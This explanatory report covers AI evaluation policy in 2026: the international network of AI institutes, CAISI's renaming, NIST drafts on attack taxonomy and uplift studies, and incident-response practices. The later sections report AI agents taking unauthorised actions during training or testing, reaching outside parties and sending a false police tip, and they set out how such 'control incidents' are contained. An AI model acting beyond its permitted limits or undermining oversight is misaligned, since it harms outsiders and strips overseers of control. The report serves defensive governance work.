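The members do not have the same powers or the same view of regulation. The EU's member, the AI Office, is a regulator, unlike the UK and US institutes. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says the office was one of the three members that ran the hacking tests. Lutnick has instructed CAISI to oppose burdensome foreign rules, and NIST says that CAISI takes part in the network to further practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

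The document does not set a level of danger or say what should follow from a bad result, so governments that disagree about both can still agree on how to measure a model. If testers in Nairobi and Tokyo get different scores, full logs and records of their settings will help them find out why, as in the pilot.

Measurement does have some connection to regulation, however. In a footnote, the network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be demonstrably valid and reproducible. A company could follow the network's advice to help meet that requirement, and CAISI would then have helped make a foreign rule workable. CAISI could reasonably defend this, because one shared method would cost American companies less than several national ones.

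Agreement will be harder to reach on safeguards than on capability, because whether a model should refuse a request can depend on local law, while the right answer to a mathematics question is the same in every member country. In the second joint test, Canada's institute found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was no longer a valid test of copyright protection, because the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. This difference may be one reason the network started with capability.

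In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, calls the network one of the most tangible policy innovations to come out of the AI summits. She wants to link the network's work with that of the UN's scientific panel on AI to define what to measure as well as how. Defining what to measure is the harder task for this network because its members' priorities now range from enforcing European law to promoting American technology.

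## October and November 2026: CAISSI and its new drafts

The US institute took its third name in autumn 2026, about two months after the international network released its best practices. The change followed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September. Over the next eight weeks, the institute helped write practices for handling incidents during AI tests and released a draft on measuring uplift.

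### A new term for AI

Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Agencies did not have to change existing regulations, contracts or historical documents, according to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

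"Super intelligence" covers the same technology as the old term, "artificial intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which refers to the definition of artificial intelligence in existing federal law. That law includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people, so a program that forecasts hospital admissions counts as "super intelligence" in a NIST document. AI researchers normally use the term for a hypothetical system that surpasses people in every domain, and readers could easily mistake a routine NIST title for a claim about capability.

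Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of SI. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that the proposal must assess whether to modify or replace the definition of AI in statute. Trump's order did not widen or narrow the technology that the term covers, but Congress could use the proposal to do so.

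The order's instructions on terminology did not mention CAISI. Replacing "AI" with "SI" would have produced the "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", but by mid-October NIST was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name puts innovation before standards, though that is little evidence of a change in priorities.

Nothing suggests that the institute's remit changed. Lutnick gave it a new list of tasks when he renamed it in June 2025, but the second renaming seems to have come without one. Its work in October also fits the 2025 list. FedScoop described the chemistry benchmark from the institute's partnership with Scale AI as a way to help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry, and the incident practices are security guidance.

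NIST adopted the new vocabulary quickly but not everywhere. By 30 September it had retitled its main page on AI, now *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name. Anyone looking for NIST's evaluation guidance now has to search for both the old and new terms.

### The SP 2400 series

NIST has also begun to number its AI drafts differently. At least two drafts from November 2026 are in the Special Publication (SP) 2400 series, whereas earlier ones had numbers such as AI 800-1.

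The first of the two, SP 2400-102e2026, came out on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. It classifies attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. According to NIST (2026), it focuses on AI agents and sorts attacks by the type of learning method, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Its intended readers include testers, although it isn't a testing procedure. Two laboratories can compare their results on "hijacking", for example, only if they use the word to mean the same thing.

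The new numbers seem to be based on the old ones. NIST published earlier editions of this classification as AI 100-2, which has apparently become 2400-102. On the same pattern, AI 800-1, the paused guidelines on misuse, would become 2400-801, which is the number NIST gave to the draft on uplift. NIST may therefore regard the new draft as the successor to those guidelines, but 801 could equally have been the first free number for a guide to evaluation.

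### The draft on uplift

CAISSI released the initial public draft of SP 2400-801, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, on 24 November 2026. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027, so a final version is unlikely before spring.

AI 800-1 covered uplift studies in part of an appendix, and SP 2400-801 is a separate guide to them. A developer also has to decide who might misuse a model, how much uplift is too much, and what to do if a study finds that much, so a guide to measuring uplift cannot replace AI 800-1 on its own. The government's most detailed advice on those decisions is still in the January 2025 draft of AI 800-1.

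The title does not limit the subject to weapons or crime. The same kind of study could measure whether a model helps nurses write better notes. But a company checking for weapons risk wants to rule out an effect, which takes more participants than detecting a large one.

### How an uplift study works

Any uplift study involves much the same decisions, whether or not the tester follows SP 2400-801. These decisions are common to randomised trials, and the draft may settle some of them differently. For example, in a laboratory trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or to use only the internet, and counted how many completed a series of laboratory tasks.

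The tester first has to choose a task that is safe to run but close enough to the harm being studied. Hong and colleagues used five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus. Success at such tasks is not the same as making a weapon. Trial participants usually have a laboratory and supplies, for example, while an attacker would have to find both without attracting attention.

The choice of participants limits what the result applies to. A trial with novices provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might ask a model better questions or might not need one. Recruits may also be less motivated than attackers, since someone paid to take part has less reason to persist after a failed attempt. The tester should assign people to groups at random, and can first sort them by experience so that one group does not by chance get most of those who have worked in a laboratory.

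A control group needs the tools people would otherwise use. That used to mean a search engine, but search engines now often show AI-written answers. A study that blocks those answers measures what AI adds in total, while one that allows them measures what one model adds to the AI everybody already has. Both are reasonable, but the results are hard to interpret if the testers don't report which they did.

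The tester then decides whether participants will use the model with its safeguards on or off. The tester should also keep the model version fixed during the study and record how much each participant uses it. If half the group hardly used the model, a small effect may be due more to their low use than to the model itself.

Testers can measure the outcome by counting how many people finish the whole task or how many complete each step. Finishing the task is closer to the harm, but it may be so rare that testers learn little from it. Completing a step is more common and so easier to measure, but a model that helps with four steps out of five may still leave a novice stuck on the last. Testers should name the main outcome before the trial begins, and graders should not know which group a participant was in.

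The required number of participants depends on how large an effect the tester wants to detect. An approximate formula for the size of each group is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ is the success rate in the control group and *p*₂ is the rate with the model. The factor of 7.85 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

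The tester should count everyone in the group to which they were assigned, including those who gave up. Suppose 5 of 76 people in a control group succeed, or 6.6%. If 20 of the rest quit in frustration and the tester drops them from the count, the rate rises to 5 of 56, or 8.9%, although nobody has done any better. The tester should also report the difference between the groups with an interval around it.

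Besides the details that any benchmark report needs, the report should give the plan as it stood before the trial, the participants' backgrounds, the number who dropped out, and the results for every outcome. Some findings are dangerous to publish. If a model gets novices past one particularly difficult step, attackers would learn from a detailed report where the model can help them. A tester can publish the design and overall rates while giving the step-by-step results and the conversations only to the developer and the government. The tester should state what the public version leaves out, so that readers do not assume the model was no help with an omitted step.

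### What nine successes can show

Hong and colleagues found that 5.2% of the group with language models completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group with only the internet. With 153 participants, these percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76.

The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, so the results are compatible with the models lowering the success rate somewhat, having no effect, or doubling it. Two more successes in the first group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%.

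The trial is much better evidence against a very large effect. If the models had enabled 30% of novices to finish, about 23 people in that group should have succeeded, and a result as low as four would be almost impossible. The table shows how many participants a trial needs to detect smaller effects, using the formula above and assuming that 6.6% succeed without a model.

| True success rate with a model | People needed in each group |
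|---|---|
| 10% | 1,030 |
| 13.2% (double) | 320 |
| 20% | 97 |
| 30% | 39 |

With about 77 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect a rise to roughly 22%, but it had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling. Ruling out a gain of more than five percentage points would require about 300 people in each group, even if the model had no effect. A five-point gain would be trivial for most products, but perhaps not for a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

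The individual tasks are more informative because more people completed them. The group with language models did better on four of the five, but none of the five differences was statistically significant. In cell culture, 69% succeeded with the models and 55% without, a difference of 14 points with an interval from about −2 to +29. If the models had no effect and the tasks were independent, the group with models would still lead on at least four of the five nearly one time in five, so a modest benefit is plausible but unproven.

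The trial's results also can't be assumed to hold for the models of late 2026, because it ran between June and August 2025 with the models of that time. OpenAI released GPT-5 as the trial was ending, and CAISI later placed GPT-5.5 about 460 points above GPT-5 on its capability scale, which corresponds to roughly 14 times the odds of solving a given task. This shows that the models have changed a great deal, but CAISI's tasks were in areas such as hacking, software and mathematics, not laboratory work, so it doesn't show that newer models would get more novices through the trial. People have also had another year to learn how to use these systems.

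This delay is a general problem with uplift studies. The models Hong and colleagues tested were at least six months old when they published their results. The trial could serve as a reference point for the cheaper comparisons between models that AI 800-1 suggested, but its results can reassure developers only about models no more capable than those tested. Developers of the strongest models would need a new trial, ideally with the same tasks and enough participants to detect a doubling.

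### Practices for incidents during tests

The other new guidance covers tests that cause harm. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. In this opinion piece, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga puts the true number at more than 80. About half of the incidents reached outsiders, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and the website for Australia's Medicare scheme.

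On 16 October 2026 CAISSI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten practices for such cases. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA meant the practices especially for agents that are not yet on the market and have reduced safeguards. CAISSI tests such models itself, so the advice is relevant to government testers too.

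The agencies defined an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that break the operator's limits on the task or undermine human oversight. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system, which need not break into anything. Making a payment or contacting a stranger without permission could count. The agencies advise preparing for near-misses as well, since these can reveal weak controls before anyone is hurt.

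| Phase | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| Prepare | Puts technical controls in place and trains its staff to respond |
| Detect | Watches for unexpected activity and checks that the monitoring works |
| Respond | Preserves and analyses evidence, and shuts down the activity |
| Recover | Confirms and strengthens containment before agents resume work |
| Report | Coordinates with those affected, notifies the government and informs the public |

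The containment advice is to give agents no more access than the task requires, watch what they do, and be able to stop them. The agencies tell organisations to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in a set-up. They also recommend outside auditors and want senior leaders to be satisfied with the level of risk before training or testing starts or resumes.

The agencies say organisations should first meet any legal duty to report, such as reporting a cybersecurity incident to CISA. They also ask organisations to share details of control incidents and near-misses with CAISSI and the NSA, and to inform the public as early as feasible where appropriate. This advice addresses a real weakness: by TechRadar's account, OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there, and a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for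 72 days. But a company can still keep an incident to itself if no law requires a report, and the advice sets no deadline for informing the public.

The TechRadar article's main objection is that the agencies wrote for the laboratories and neglected the victims, few of whom train or test agents. This is partly unfair, because the agencies tell laboratories to coordinate with affected parties and to set up channels for outsiders to report problems. But they do not tell a hospital or a ministry how to recognise an agent in its own systems, and a laboratory that had failed to notice the incident could not warn it.

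The article also criticises the agencies for leaving out actions that result from an attacker's hidden instructions. The distinction is reasonable because an attacker's involvement points to a different cause and remedy. But it may be hard to apply in the first hours of an incident, when nobody knows whether the agent acted alone. An organisation would do better to begin the same response in both cases and classify the incident later.

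The practices bring the US institute closer to addressing loss of human control, which its guidance had largely left out. Lutnick's task list favoured "demonstrable" risks, and the laboratories had demonstrated this risk by October 2026. The agencies tell organisations how to contain an agent and respond to an incident, but they still don't explain how to measure a model's tendency to act without permission.

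### NIST's plan to revise its incident guide

ExecutiveGov reports that the practices draw on SP 800-61, NIST's general guide to handling cybersecurity incidents. NIST's larger task is to revise that guide for AI. It began collecting advice on the revision at a May workshop, which it says more than 400 people attended.

According to MeriTalk, NIST may add a part on harm that involves no cyberattack because cybersecurity teams are used to looking for an intruder, and an AI system can do damage without one. If a chatbot gives patients the wrong dose of a drug, there may be no attacker to remove and nothing in the network to repair.

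Participants in the workshop also warned that automated attacks and failing agents may move faster than people can respond. They wanted better evidence too, but this conflicts with privacy. Investigators need the prompts, answers and records of tool use that show what a system did, and these may contain a customer's medical history or a company's secrets. NIST is considering changes to its guidance on keeping logs and plans further work on what organisations should share after an incident.

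NIST also plans to set up a group where organisations can compare their experience and rehearse responses. It has set no deadlines for any of this work.
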